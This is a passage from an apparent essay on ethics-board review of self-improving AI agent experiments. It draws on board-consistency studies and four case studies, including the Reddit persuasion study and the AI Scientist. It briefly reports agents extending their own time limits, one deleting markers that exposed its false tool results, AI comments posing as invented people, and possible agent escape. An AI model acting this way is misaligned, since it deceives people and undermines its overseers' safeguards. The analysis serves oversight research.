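The ethics flags are closer to what a board would do. In 2021, reviewers could flag a paper for specialist ethics review if something about it worried them. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average. The committees agreed on more than 95% of papers, but almost entirely because they flagged so few, and the kappa is only 0.11.

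With numbers this small, a few more shared flags would change the kappa a lot. The flags covered subjects such as bias, privacy and legal compliance. They came from ordinary reviewers who were deciding whether a paper needed specialist attention, not whether the research was acceptable. The ethics reviewers might have agreed with one another much more often if they had all seen the same papers.

But a university would also need somebody to notice that an agent experiment needs a closer look before any specialist sees it. At NeurIPS, this depended heavily on who happened to read the paper, even though the readers knew the field. Factual screening questions, such as whether the system can run its own code, would make the decision depend less on the reader.

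### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. Two committees that accepted papers by number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. They argue that if errors are unavoidable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that no particular type of paper is always rejected.

In reviews of agent experiments, boards with different habits will catch some flaws that boards with the same blind spot would all miss. But an agent that escapes because of one careless approval may harm people far from that university, whereas a wrongly rejected paper can go to another conference. Variety among boards is useful mainly if they tell one another what they found.

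Cortes and Lawrence also tried to measure the reviewers' accuracy by counting the papers' citations seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak correlation among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at identifying influential ones, though they accept that citations are a flawed measure of a paper's worth.

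Agent experiments have no outcome measure comparable to a citation count. If a run ends without an escape, the safeguards may have been good or the agent may never have tested them. Finding out which boards judge well by waiting for real disasters would be slow and harmful.

A better test would combine designs that researchers have already used. Experimenters could write versions of the invented agent proposal with known flaws, as Goldman and Katz did with medical protocols, and vary at random which flaws each version contains. Some versions should be sound, because a board that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect. The boards should believe that the applications are real and be able to question the applicants, as in Gale's study. The experimenters would then make only the changes that each board asked for and count the flaws left in the approved version.

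Such an experiment would measure both consistency and accuracy, and it could compare ordinary boards with boards that had added a security expert. But it could test only for flaws that somebody already knew how to plant, which would have excluded the flaw that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet.

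## Records of studies reviewed at many institutions

A medical trial often runs at many hospitals, and each hospital's ethics board may have to approve the same plan. Researchers can use the paperwork to see how the boards differ without running an experiment. The boards' decisions also had real consequences, unlike those in some experiments. But the records are incomplete, because a hospital whose board refuses a trial doesn't join it, and the trial's files may not include the refusal.

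Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, examined 16 American boards that had approved the same intensive-care trial. The trial compared ventilation using the traditional volume of air per breath with ventilation using less, in patients with acute lung injury, who are often too ill to consent for themselves. One board waived consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three let hospitals enrol prisoners.

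The consent forms differed too. Only three of the 16 contained every basic element that federal rules require. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four, for a total of 25 omissions. The reading level needed ranged from about eighth grade to some university education.

A board that allows telephone consent may have considered the question and reached a defensible view. An element missing from a consent form is harder to defend because, unless the board deliberately waived it, somebody overlooked an item on a published list, in the document boards usually examine most closely. Boards have no such list for containing AI agents, so they would have even less to remind them of what an application left out.

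Stair, Reed and colleagues (2001) followed one asthma protocol through 44 American boards in *Variation in Institutional Review Board Responses to a Standard Protocol for a Multicenter Clinical Trial*. The boards' first responses varied widely, and almost all the boards required changes to the consent form. All 44 eventually approved the basic protocol.

*Differences between Research Ethics Committees* (2007), a literature review by Edwards, Stone and Swift, suggests that this was typical. Of the 26 articles it found that reported differences between committees, only five reported that some committees approved what others rejected.

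### Are the decisions arbitrary?

A common complaint is that the outcome of an ethics review depends on which board conducts it. An article on the Future of Privacy Forum's website, *Scientists Are Just as Confused About the Ethics of Big-Data Research*, quotes a version of this complaint, which says that decisions may vary with the board's membership, the university and "what they're feeling that day".

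The older records don't support the strongest form of this complaint, that approval depends on a committee's mood. If it did, committees should often reach different verdicts on the same study, but Edwards, Stone and Swift found few reports of this. Trace and Kolstoe likewise conclude from earlier studies that committees are fairly consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons.

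Five out of 26 is still a poor estimate of how often boards disagree, because it counts articles rather than decisions. A study of approved consent forms can't include refusals. Boards also tend to negotiate, so two that disagreed at first may both record an approval. In Gale's experiment, three British committees refused a trial that nine others approved.

A more defensible complaint is that boards usually approve conventional medical studies but differ widely in what they require first. Many of these requirements are minor. People who run trials told the interviewers for *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* (2019) that inconsistencies between British committees tended to involve subtle changes to wording or method. The interviewees found these inconsistencies very irritating but couldn't confidently blame them for poor recruitment. In an experiment on an AI agent, the requirements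 could matter more than the decision to approve, because only some boards might insist on the change that keeps the agent contained.

### What later records add

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) found that 61 of the publications it analysed (31%) dealt with variation between ethics boards. Only 26 (13%) compared boards' performance with an existing standard or law, and several of those found that boards applied the same guidelines differently.

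*Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* (2019) describes researchers' attempts to get permission across Europe and in Israel for an observational study of the genetics of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In three countries, centres made inconsistent decisions, and one country didn't allow any of its citizens to take part. Italy and Israel both had national guidance, but local institutions interpreted it differently, and only some of the centres that wanted to join received approval.

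National guidance therefore doesn't guarantee that committees will reach the same decision. In a smaller example, from the British exercise on Chinese herbal medicine, Trace and Kolstoe found that committees differed over what counted as "storage" of human tissue, even though the same Act applied to all of them. If universities adopted a common rule that agents must run in an "isolated environment", boards could similarly disagree about whether a machine that can reach a package server is isolated.

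Repeated review is also slow. Investigators on the European sepsis study calculated that it lost a combined 74 months of recruitment over its first two years in the nine countries where approval took more than a month. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (2024), a case report from Ireland, cites a national study that was delayed six to eight months by applications to several boards.

### The dispute over variation

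Critics of variation between committees argue that it is unfair. Two patients in the same trial face the same risks, so it is hard to see why one should get a complete consent form and the other a form with four omissions. Researchers with identical plans can also complain if one of them has to do months of extra work.

Variation between boards also creates an incentive to look for the most lenient one, and American regulators would be slow to notice a lenient board. According to GAO, one of the agencies within HHS aims for only three or four routine inspections a year. Visiting each of the roughly 2,300 boards once would take more than 500 years at that rate, though boards can also face inspections over specific concerns.

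In the Harvard Medical School essay *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, the bioethics graduate Griffen Allen defends some of the variation. Allen argues that people can reasonably disagree about how to weigh a risk, and that the right answer may depend on who bears it. For example, losing the ability to do strenuous exercise may matter more to soldiers on active duty than to elderly patients. A board that knows its population can account for this, while a uniform rule would treat both groups alike.

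Allen doesn't defend all variation. He thinks some of it comes from ignorance of the rules, and that some boards might understate risks for financial reasons. He also thinks reasonable disagreements look arbitrary to outsiders because boards rarely publish their reasons, and he suggests opening decisions to public comment. In a talk, McWhirter and Eckstein describe the same problem in Australia. They accept that ethics committees can justifiably disagree, but point out that Australian committees' decisions are not public and that institutions don't have to offer an appeal.

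The argument that local review reflects local values is weaker than it sounds. For *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from boards at 34 American institutions, for about two hours each. All of them preferred local review, and several said it reflected their community's values, but none gave a clear example of communities with different values. One chair contrasted his rural area with a big city, but the differences he described were that rural residents knew less about research and might have to drive three hours to take part.

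Klitzman concludes that differences between boards seemed to come more from institutional culture, past events and the personalities of chairs or outspoken members. The interviewees ran local boards or sat on them, so they had reason to defend them, which makes their failure to give an example more telling.

Local boards did better with local facts. One board reviewed a parenting-skills study meant to help young mothers who lacked family support. The researchers had chosen a private hospital that didn't treat the poor patients who stood to benefit most. The written plan met almost all the requirements, so a distant board might have missed this problem and approved it. The local board knew the hospital and asked the researchers to advertise the study elsewhere.

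Some people would avoid the dispute by limiting committees to applying written codes consistently. Trace and Kolstoe accept that this is easier to achieve, but object that new research raises questions no code has settled. Self-improving agents are a good example, because a board that only applied the existing code would find no human subjects and end its review.

### Which local conditions matter for an agent?

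Suppose two universities receive the invented proposal. The first would run the agent on a disconnected machine in a locked room, and the second would use a computing cluster that shares passwords with its teaching hospital. The first university's board could approve the application and the second's could refuse the same one without being inconsistent, because an agent that escaped at the second university could reach patients' records.

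The risk can also depend on whether the university has security staff on duty at night, whether the research group has followed its own monitoring plan in the past, and which country's computer misuse laws apply. A local board, or the IT office it consults, is better placed to check most of these things than a committee in another city.

A university's willingness to accept risk is a much weaker reason to decide differently. In Allen's example, the soldiers and the elderly patients would bear the risks that their boards were weighing. If an agent leaves the campus and breaks into a company's servers, the victims belong to neither university. Staff and students might reasonably accept a higher chance that an experiment disrupts their own teaching network, but they can't accept risks on behalf of a company like Hugging Face or its customers. Boards therefore need a common minimum standard for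 harm to outsiders, although the equipment needed to meet it will vary.

Local conditions matter least when the group wants to publish the finished agent, because once anyone can download it, a site's locked room and night staff are irrelevant. Two boards might still disagree in good faith about whether the benefits of openness outweigh the danger of misuse, but they would be answering the same question. If several groups had similar agents, approval from the most permissive board would be enough to make such an agent available to everyone.

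### One board for all sites

The most direct remedy is to have one board review a study for every institution involved. The US National Institutes of Health announced in June 2016 that it would require this for most multi-site studies it funds. The revised Common Rule has a similar requirement for federally supported research at more than one American institution.

There is reasonable evidence that relying on one committee's review saves time. In a German cohort study of COVID-19 patients, the median wait for a positive ethics vote was under two weeks. According to *Ethical and coordinative challenges in setting up a national cohort study*, approval was significantly faster where a site's committee adopted the vote of the first committee to review the study. The pandemic can't easily explain this difference between sites in the same study, though it may have sped up approval at all of them.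 Klitzman also cites research showing that central boards reduce time, staff effort and costs, but that research did not assess the quality of their reviews.

When a single board reviews a study for every site, all the sites get the same decision, including any mistake in it. Suppose ten universities plan to run the same agent experiment with the same hidden flaw, and any board has a 30% chance of missing it. If the boards' errors are independent, the outcomes are as follows.

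| Arrangement | Average number of flawed runs | Chance of at least one | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten boards that don't communicate | 3 | 97% | Under 0.001% |
| One board for all ten universities | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Ten boards that share every flaw they find before any run starts | Almost 0 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

The single board and the ten silent boards allow the same number of flawed runs on average. If each flawed run does similar, limited damage, the single board is no safer and could let all ten flawed runs through together. But if one escape could do most of the damage, the single board is much better, because ten separate boards give the flaw ten chances to get through.

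Separate boards that share their findings do best by far, but only because the example assumes the boards' errors are independent. If no board has a member who understands sandboxes, they may all miss the flaw, and sharing won't help. Ten boards also do ten times the work, and single review was meant to remove that waste.

People involved in trials seem to want ethics committees to work together. In the survey *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* (2026), 76% of researchers and 82% of committee members thought that a committee that approves a trial should communicate with committees at the other sites. Only 21% of researchers and 31% of members wanted to keep fully separate reviews, but even fewer members (16%) supported regional or national committees. Researchers most often favoured a designated committee, and members most often favoured a joint review.

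American boards were also wary of central boards before the federal requirements. Klitzman cites a survey in which 76% of medical school boards had never used one. His interviewees said that central boards varied in quality, depending on who sat on them. Who chooses the board also matters more when there is only one. The Common Rule lets the lead institution propose the board, subject to the funding agency's acceptance, so a group of universities could put forward whichever of their boards asked the fewest questions.

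Dividing the review of agents would preserve some local knowledge. One expert board could examine the code, the base model and the plan for release, while each university's security office checked its own network and could stop the run there. Klitzman notes that several American proposals for central review would likewise let local boards accept, reject or amend the central decision. If local boards did so often, much of the delay would return.

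### Boards pooled across universities

Universities could also share boards without giving all the work to one of them. Alexandra Dirksen and colleagues proposed this for information technology in *Don't Patch the Researcher, Patch the Game* (2024). *Responsible research* (2025), an announcement from Dirksen's university, TU Braunschweig, explains how the proposed "Federated Ethics Boards" would work.

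Researchers would submit a project to a central office while still designing it. The office would assign it at random to a panel from one of the participating institutions, taking into account the panel's technical specialism, knowledge of the field and reliability. The panel would help improve the design and then certify it. The researchers could show the certificate to conferences and funders. A public database would record some of the decisions.

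This would let a university without a sandbox expert use another university's when it reviews research on agents, and it would prevent researchers from picking a lenient panel. It would also give computer scientists who have no local committee somewhere to apply. In Germany, according to TU Braunschweig, medical and psychology departments often have access to a committee, but computing and engineering departments may not.

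Random assignment prevents researchers from choosing their panel, but it doesn't make the panels agree. It could make outcomes depend more on luck, because two groups in the same department might be assigned panels with different standards. Assignment would also be less random for unusual subjects. If only two panels in the network understood self-improving agents, every such proposal would go to one of them, and their members might well know the applicants.

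The database could reduce inconsistency over time by letting panels consult earlier decisions, but it would need limits. Some of the security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted conferences to publish their ethics reviews, partly because reviewers had already written them. Others pointed out that the discussions may contain sensitive details. A published review of an agent experiment might, for example, describe an unfixed security flaw in a university's network.

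The federated system is still a proposal, but some universities already pool ethics review in simpler ways. The Joint Ethics Committee of Bavarian Universities issued more than 350 ethics votes in its first five years, 150 of them in 2024, according to OTH Regensburg's *Five years of research ethics*. SRH University and Heidelberg University of Education run a joint committee with equal numbers of members from each. SRH University claims on its *Ethics Committee* page that this combines their expertise and makes votes more independent.

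These committees show that universities can share review and that researchers will use the service. Neither university offers evidence that the decisions are better than those of separate boards, and both have an interest in praising their own arrangements. The Bavarian figures also suggest that a shared committee with 150 votes in one year would need many more reviewers, or much more of their time, to inspect the code behind each application.

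A lighter version would pool only the experts. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) suggests that a conference or professional organisation could recruit people for authors to consult about ethics. For research on agents, the pool could include someone who knows how sandboxes fail. Each board would keep its own vote, but it would still have to recognise when it needed an expert's advice.

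### Language models as a first screen

Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, propose building language models to read every application before a board does. Developers would train the models further on the literature about review boards and on an institution's own records, and let them look up current rules and policies. The models would check applications for missing information and contradictions, compare them with past decisions and flag possible problems. Human members would make the difficult judgments and the final decision.

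Boards often have no searchable record of their past decisions, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues think contributes to inconsistency. A member who vaguely remembers a similar study from four years ago can't easily find out what the board required.

The early evidence is thin, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies. They cite one study that gave seven cases to four language models. Every model identified several ethical issues in each case, but there were also important omissions, and the study recommended using models only alongside human review. Models have improved a great deal since then, so its results are a poor guide to what current ones would do.

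Checking for contradictions is probably the most useful task a model could do when reviewing agent proposals. If applicants write on page 2 that the agent is isolated, but list in an appendix a server that downloads packages from the internet, a model could put the two passages side by side, while a board member without security training might never connect them. The model would be much less help if the applicants had left the server out, because it would have only their text to check.

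Past decisions are also a poor source of guidance on agents. Most boards have never reviewed one, so a model trained on their records would mainly learn what boards ask about consent forms and privacy. It would repeat the boards' mistakes too. If some of the records came from boards that had omitted required elements from consent forms, like the 13 that Silverman and colleagues found, the model would learn to accept such forms.

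Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that members will think less carefully if they believe a model has already done the hard part. They also suggest that members could check the written reasoning newer models provide. This might expose a bad argument, but it won't reveal a danger the reasoning leaves out. A board with no security expert would be the most tempted to rely on the model and the least able to notice such an omission.

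If many universities used the same model, they would also share a reviewer, even if each kept its own board, and the model's errors could be repeated at all of them. Applicants could make this worse by revising their drafts until the model raised no objections. A university could check what the model misses by giving it applications with known flaws, and could ask board members to write down their own concerns before seeing the model's output.

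## Four computing projects and the boards that saw them

Even a careful review board can prevent harm only if it sees a project in time and can act on what it finds. Four computing projects whose dealings with review boards became public help show how review can fail. A project may lie outside the board's remit, the board may lack technical knowledge, the researchers may tell it too little or too late, or it may have no power to enforce its advice.

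Three of the projects became well known because outsiders objected to them, and the fourth because it was a technical success. Bad projects cause no scandal if a board quietly stops them or nobody notices them, so these cases show how review can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Encore

In 2014, Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster of the Georgia Institute of Technology began measuring which websites governments were blocking. Their system, Encore, relied on owners of ordinary websites adding a line of code to a page. When someone opened the page, the code made their browser try to load a small item, such as an icon, from a site that might be blocked, and then report to the researchers whether the item had loaded. Encore collected results from more than 100 countries without needing volunteers there to install anything.

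The visitors hadn't agreed to this, and most would never have noticed it, but an internet provider or police force that kept records could see that their computers had requested a banned website. Because of the risk to users in countries with repressive governments, Hantke and colleagues list Encore among the controversies that made security researchers take ethics more seriously.

The researchers say they discussed the project informally with Georgia Tech's board before collecting data, and that the conclusion was that it was not human-subjects research. They requested a formal review later in 2014, after a conference's reviewers were sceptical, but the board declined. Princeton's board took the same view in early 2015, after Feamster moved there.

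The researchers became more cautious without a board telling them to. Months before Georgia Tech's formal answer, they limited the measurements to a few large sites such as Facebook and YouTube. So many pages embed these sites' buttons and videos that browsers often contact them anyway, and one more request would look less suspicious.

SIGCOMM, the networking conference that published the paper in 2015, printed a statement above it in which the programme committee said it endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. The committee added that it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not consulted their boards or if the boards had found the research unethical. But the conference was giving weight to an ethical judgment that the boards had not made, since they had decided only that the study was not theirs to review.

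The most obvious fault is in the boards' remit. Burnett and Feamster were collecting information about networks, not about the people using them, so the boards could reasonably conclude that there were no human subjects. A 2020 analysis by Kevin Macnish and Jeroen van der Ham offers another explanation. According to Hantke and colleagues, it uses Encore as one of two cases that illustrate problems with institutional review, particularly boards' lack of technical expertise.

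Both explanations could be true. A board member who knew how internet providers log traffic would have seen more quickly that a request for an icon could be traced to a household. But that member might still have read the rules as the boards did, because being put in danger doesn't make someone a research subject. The published decisions are stronger evidence that the boards had a narrow remit than that they lacked technical knowledge.

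The same gap could arise with the invented agent proposal. If a board answered only the question about human subjects, the group could later tell a conference that it had consulted its board, which had raised no objection.

### Flawed patches for Linux

Linux depends on maintainers, developers who check changes that people send in by email. Kangjie Lu's research group at the University of Minnesota wanted to find out whether an attacker could get security flaws past them by disguising the flaws as small repairs. The group called such changes "hypocrite commits".

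The group ran its test on real maintainers without their knowledge. The kernel developer Kees Cook quotes the group's letter of apology in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). In the letter, the group says it submitted four patches between 9 and 21 August 2020, one of which was valid, and that the experiment affected no other open-source software.

The researchers did not consult the university's board before the study because they did not think they were doing research on people. After security researchers criticised the work in late 2020, the group published a clarification saying that the board had since reviewed the study and issued a letter stating that it was not human research. The maintainers had already dealt with the patches by the time of that review, so even a strict board could not have protected them.

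The dispute grew in April 2021, when new patches arrived from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment and announced a ban on the university's contributions. Readers who discussed the affair on LWN, a news site about Linux, thought the newer patches were poor but sent in good faith. If so, the original deception had also damaged the standing of colleagues who had nothing to do with it.

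Linux's Technical Advisory Board, a group of developers that advises the Linux Foundation, published a report on 5 May 2021. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the report reviewed all the earlier changes the paper's authors had contributed to Linux. The report recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to best practice for researchers who work with kernel developers. The board would write the guide with researchers. LWN's editor helped with the report, so LWN's summary is not independent.

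According to a reader's comment on LWN, the report thanks 85 developers for reviewing the university's code again. None of them had agreed to take part in a study, and most had probably never seen any of the four patches.

Lu's group withdrew its paper, which a leading security conference had accepted, and on 7 May apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project. Cook accepted the apology and thanked the group for its earlier bug fixes. Hantke and colleagues count the affair among the incidents that led security conferences to introduce their own ethics policies and committees.

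The board's decision remained controversial. One LWN commenter, who had been among the first to complain to the conference, argued that the study was clearly research on human subjects because it deliberately deceived people and wasted their time. In his view, a research group can't decide for itself whether such an experiment is ethical. Another commenter thought it absurd to compare a bad patch with medical experiments, and pointed out that companies routinely send their own staff fake phishing messages. A third replied that someone senior at the company usually authorises those tests, and that employees usually accept them as a condition of using its systems.

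The researchers argued that they had studied the process for accepting patches, not the maintainers, and had collected no personal information. This resembles the reasoning in the Encore case but is weaker, because Encore's researchers never dealt with the visitors, while Lu's group exchanged emails with maintainers and learned from their replies whether the deception had worked. Under the Common Rule, that interaction could make the maintainers human subjects, but only if the researchers obtained information about them. It is debatable whether a maintainer's failure to spot a flaw is information about the maintainer or about the process.

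At least two things probably went wrong. The board learned of the study too late, and it placed the study outside its remit. Lack of technical knowledge may have contributed, but the public record doesn't settle this. One commenter suggested that the board might have been misled or might not have understood the scope of the work, but acknowledged that it might equally have questioned everything carefully.

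A university group could easily repeat this episode with a coding agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine study kept its agents out of real software projects, but a group that wanted a more realistic test might let its agent send repairs to them and count how many the maintainers accepted. The agent would then learn from the responses of volunteers who didn't know they were grading it. Even without any intent to harm, the agent could send far more than four patches, and if it had learned to cheat on tests, its repairs might only look correct.

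### AI-written comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether a language model could change people's minds on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers broke the forum's rules by posting more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them.

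Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model used the past posts of the person who had started the debate to guess their age, gender, ethnicity and political views, so that the first model could tailor its argument to them.

Unlike the Minnesota board, the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the project in advance, in April 2024. The university later said the committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the committee's recommendations were not legally binding, and the researchers remained responsible for the study.

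The researchers told the moderators about the study only after they had finished posting. The moderators complained to the university and made the matter public in April 2025. They also wrote that the researchers had shown the committee a plan for arguments based on people's values, then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

The researchers replied that a team member had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. After the study was widely criticized and Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. The university announced that the committee would review such studies more strictly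 and consult online communities beforehand.

The committee's main weakness was its lack of power. It had recognised the problems that later caused the outcry, but the researchers went ahead without solving them. If the moderators are right about the switch to personalised arguments, the committee also lacked information about the most intrusive part of the study. It showed little sign of lacking technical knowledge, since its advice to obey the forum's rules required none.

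But more power might not have been enough. The university's first reply suggests that people there still considered the study acceptable after learning what had happened. A committee with a veto might have approved the study and made the same advice a condition, or accepted the argument that disclosure would ruin the experiment.

An American board can refuse a study under the Common Rule, but the rule doesn't cover an agent experiment without human subjects. A board that reviewed one would have only as much authority as the university chose to give it. Like the Zurich committee, it could end up offering good advice that the researchers are free to ignore.

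The Zurich researchers could at least have gone back to the committee when they decided to make their comments more personal. A self-improving agent may change the method overnight without any researcher deciding to, so there may be no similar decision to take back to the committee.

### The AI Scientist

The fourth project, the AI Scientist, is closest to a self-improving agent. Researchers at UBC, Sakana AI, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford built it to take a machine learning study from idea to finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the system.

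In the more independent of the AI Scientist's two versions, the experiments form a branching tree. The system writes several programs, runs them, repairs some that fail and tries to improve those that work. After each of four stages, a language model picks the most promising program as the starting point for the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds on earlier versions in a similar way, but the AI Scientist changes the code of its experiments, not its own code, so it is not a self-improving agent in the strict sense.

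In UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), co-author Shengran Hu says that one of the most exciting possibilities is that the system "could improve itself", using its discoveries to become better at making further discoveries. This is a hope for later versions, and the workshop experiment did not test it.

The researchers proposed to send papers written entirely by the system to a workshop at ICLR, where human referees would judge them alongside ordinary submissions. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed to this. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team limited itself to three papers after discussions with the organisers, to avoid overburdening the referees.

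People still made some of the choices. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system produced about 40 ideas and the team chose three. The team then ran each idea several times and submitted the best resulting paper, without editing the text or the code.

The three papers were among 43 that the workshop reviewed. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew all three, as it had planned from the start, because researchers had not yet agreed on whether to publish work written by AI. Sakana AI says the organisers never made a final decision on the highest-scoring paper and could in theory have rejected it.

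### What UBC's board approved

The *Nature* paper's short ethics statement reports that UBC's Behavioural Research Ethics Board approved the study under protocol H24-02652, and identifies the peer reviewers as the human participants. Under the approved protocol, the team told reviewers that a small number of submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. Reviewers could opt out of assessing papers that might be AI-generated, and the team withdrew its papers afterwards whatever the result.

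The paper's main text also links the approval to the workshop experiment, and the list of contributions credits Cong Lu with leading the approval process "for the workshop experiments". The statement doesn't give the date of the approval, but the team says it notified the reviewers in accordance with the approved protocol, which suggests that the board gave its approval before the reviewing began.

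In its announcement of the *Nature* paper, Sakana AI says that it obtained approval "for our experiments", which a reader could take to include the thousands of lines of code that the system wrote and ran. The ethics statement supports only a narrower reading, that the board approved a study of how human reviewers respond to AI-written papers.

The statement doesn't mention the system's isolation, its internet access or the publication of its code. UBC's board may still have discussed these, since a short statement can leave things out. But the approval isn't evidence that an ethics board examined an AI research agent and found it safe.

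The published accounts also differ slightly on what the reviewers knew. Yamada and colleagues write in one place that the reviewers learned beforehand that some submissions might be AI-generated, and in another that the reviewers were "informed of the experiment only after peer review". Both could be true if the reviewers received a general warning first and the details later. The *Nature* paper instead says they were told that some submissions *were* AI-generated. Consent depends partly on such wording, because someone who thinks AI papers are only a possibility has less reason to opt out.

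On this evidence, there is no clear fault in how the board handled the human side. The reviewers could decline, the organisers had agreed and the extra work was small. The team sought permission before publishing individual reviews, and left out the one whose author didn't reply. The workshop's reviewers were in a much better position than the Linux maintainers, although both groups spent time judging work whose origin the researchers had concealed.

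### What a wider review could have asked

An earlier version of the system illustrates the questions that a review limited to human participants would miss. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that this version had "minimal direct sandboxing". In one run, the system changed its code to save a copy of its progress at every step, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. It also sometimes imported unfamiliar software libraries.

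None of this seems to have hurt anyone, and the researchers reported it themselves. But the time limit was a safeguard, and the system could edit the code that contained it. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents similarly deleted the markers that exposed its false tool results. A board with a security expert could have asked which of its own limits each system could change.

The 2024 paper recommends strict sandboxing, including limits on storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The later version of the system needed more access because it could search the web to check whether its ideas were new, and its instructions encouraged it to download datasets from Hugging Face. A reviewer can easily check a rule that allows one outside address, but each further exception adds more to investigate.

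A supplement to the preprint *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) states that each experiment runs as a separate process and can interact with the operating system only through controlled reading and writing of files in its own folder. Running a program as a separate process does not in itself stop it from opening other files or contacting other machines, so something else must enforce the restriction. A reviewer would want to know what enforced it and how that fitted with the downloads.

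The workshop also shows how much a reader can miss without looking at the code. When the team inspected the program behind the successful paper, it found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. Yamada and colleagues' summary of the referees' criticisms does not mention this overlap. The referees wanted a better explanation of the method and tests on more kinds of model and task. This does not mean they were careless, because they were judging a four-page paper. A board that reads only an application is in much the same position.

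But checking the code takes time. In the abstract of a talk at the workshop on *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada writes that verifying the system's output is "time-intensive". Yamada's team had built the system and was examining three papers, while a volunteer board would have to inspect unfamiliar code for every agent experiment at its university.

The ethics statement also leaves out publication. The team released the code of both versions, so other people can run them with newer models and without the team's precautions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such systems could carry out unethical or dangerous experiments, and call for more research on keeping open-ended AI safe. A board could have asked whether the release should wait for some of that research, if its remit allowed it.

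The Darwin Gödel Machine shows the limits of this kind of approval. Four of its five creators also worked on the AI Scientist, and UBC took part in both projects. Of the two systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine is the one that rewrites its own code, but only the AI Scientist went to an ethics board, because people would referee its papers.

### Which repairs would have helped

Each of the three controversies suggests a way to improve review, but a change that helps in one case may do nothing in another. The table gives a rough judgment of what each change would have achieved on its own.

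| Change to the review | Encore | Linux patches | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board also considers harm to people who are not research subjects | Probably helpful, because the researchers asked early | Too late unless the researchers also applied before starting | Little difference, because the committee did review the study |
| A technical expert joins the board | Possibly helpful, if the expert could persuade the others to take the case | Little difference after the patches had gone out | Little difference, because the committee saw the main problems |
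| Researchers must apply before starting and report changes | Little difference to an early informal consultation | Helpful only if the board then accepted the case | Helpful if the moderators are right about the change of method |
| The board's conditions are binding | No conditions to enforce | No conditions to enforce | Helpful if the committee had insisted on its advice |

These are guesses about what boards would have done, and people who know the cases might fill in some cells differently. For example, Encore's researchers might have reached the same compromise about which sites to test whether or not a board had taken part.

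The table suggests that adding an AI expert to a university's board would achieve little if nothing else changed. The expert might never see the application, because the project involves no human subjects, or might ask for an air gap that the research group is free to refuse.

A university could give the board some power without a new law by requiring approval before anyone uses its computing cluster for agents that run their own code. The staff who manage the cluster could then refuse to start an unapproved run, or stop one that broke the conditions of its approval. This would be harder to ignore than the advice in Zurich and would come earlier than the letter in Minnesota. It wouldn't cover a group that rented its computers from a cloud company, unless the university also attached the requirement to research money.

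## Whose interests reviewers serve

A board with the power to stop a run may be reluctant to use it, because a refusal can hurt a company, a colleague or the university. Money from the industry under review could capture a board, as could the host university's interest in grants and reputation. A board could also be captured through a shared outlook, if its reviewers come from the field they judge and see its experiments much as the applicants do.

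Such a tie doesn't prove that anyone made a biased decision. A professor who consults for an AI company may still be very critical of it, and friendship can lead reviewers who have never taken industry money to approve a proposal uncritically.

| Route to capture | Evidence of a tie | Evidence that the tie changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the industry | Members receive fees, grants, shares or computing time | Members with ties are easier on a company's proposals than members without ties who read the same ones |
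| The university's interest | The board answers to officials who raise research money | Verdicts on similar proposals change when a large grant or a possible scandal is involved |
| Shared outlook | Members build agents themselves or work with the applicants | Reviewers from the field excuse dangers that equally knowledgeable outsiders object to |

Most research covers only board members' ties to industry, not whether those ties affect studies. Eric Campbell, who worked on both of the main surveys of board members, acknowledged this in comments published by Imaging Technology News. He said that to show an effect, researchers would instead have to start from cases where something went wrong and trace whether a relationship had played a part.

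### Board members with company ties

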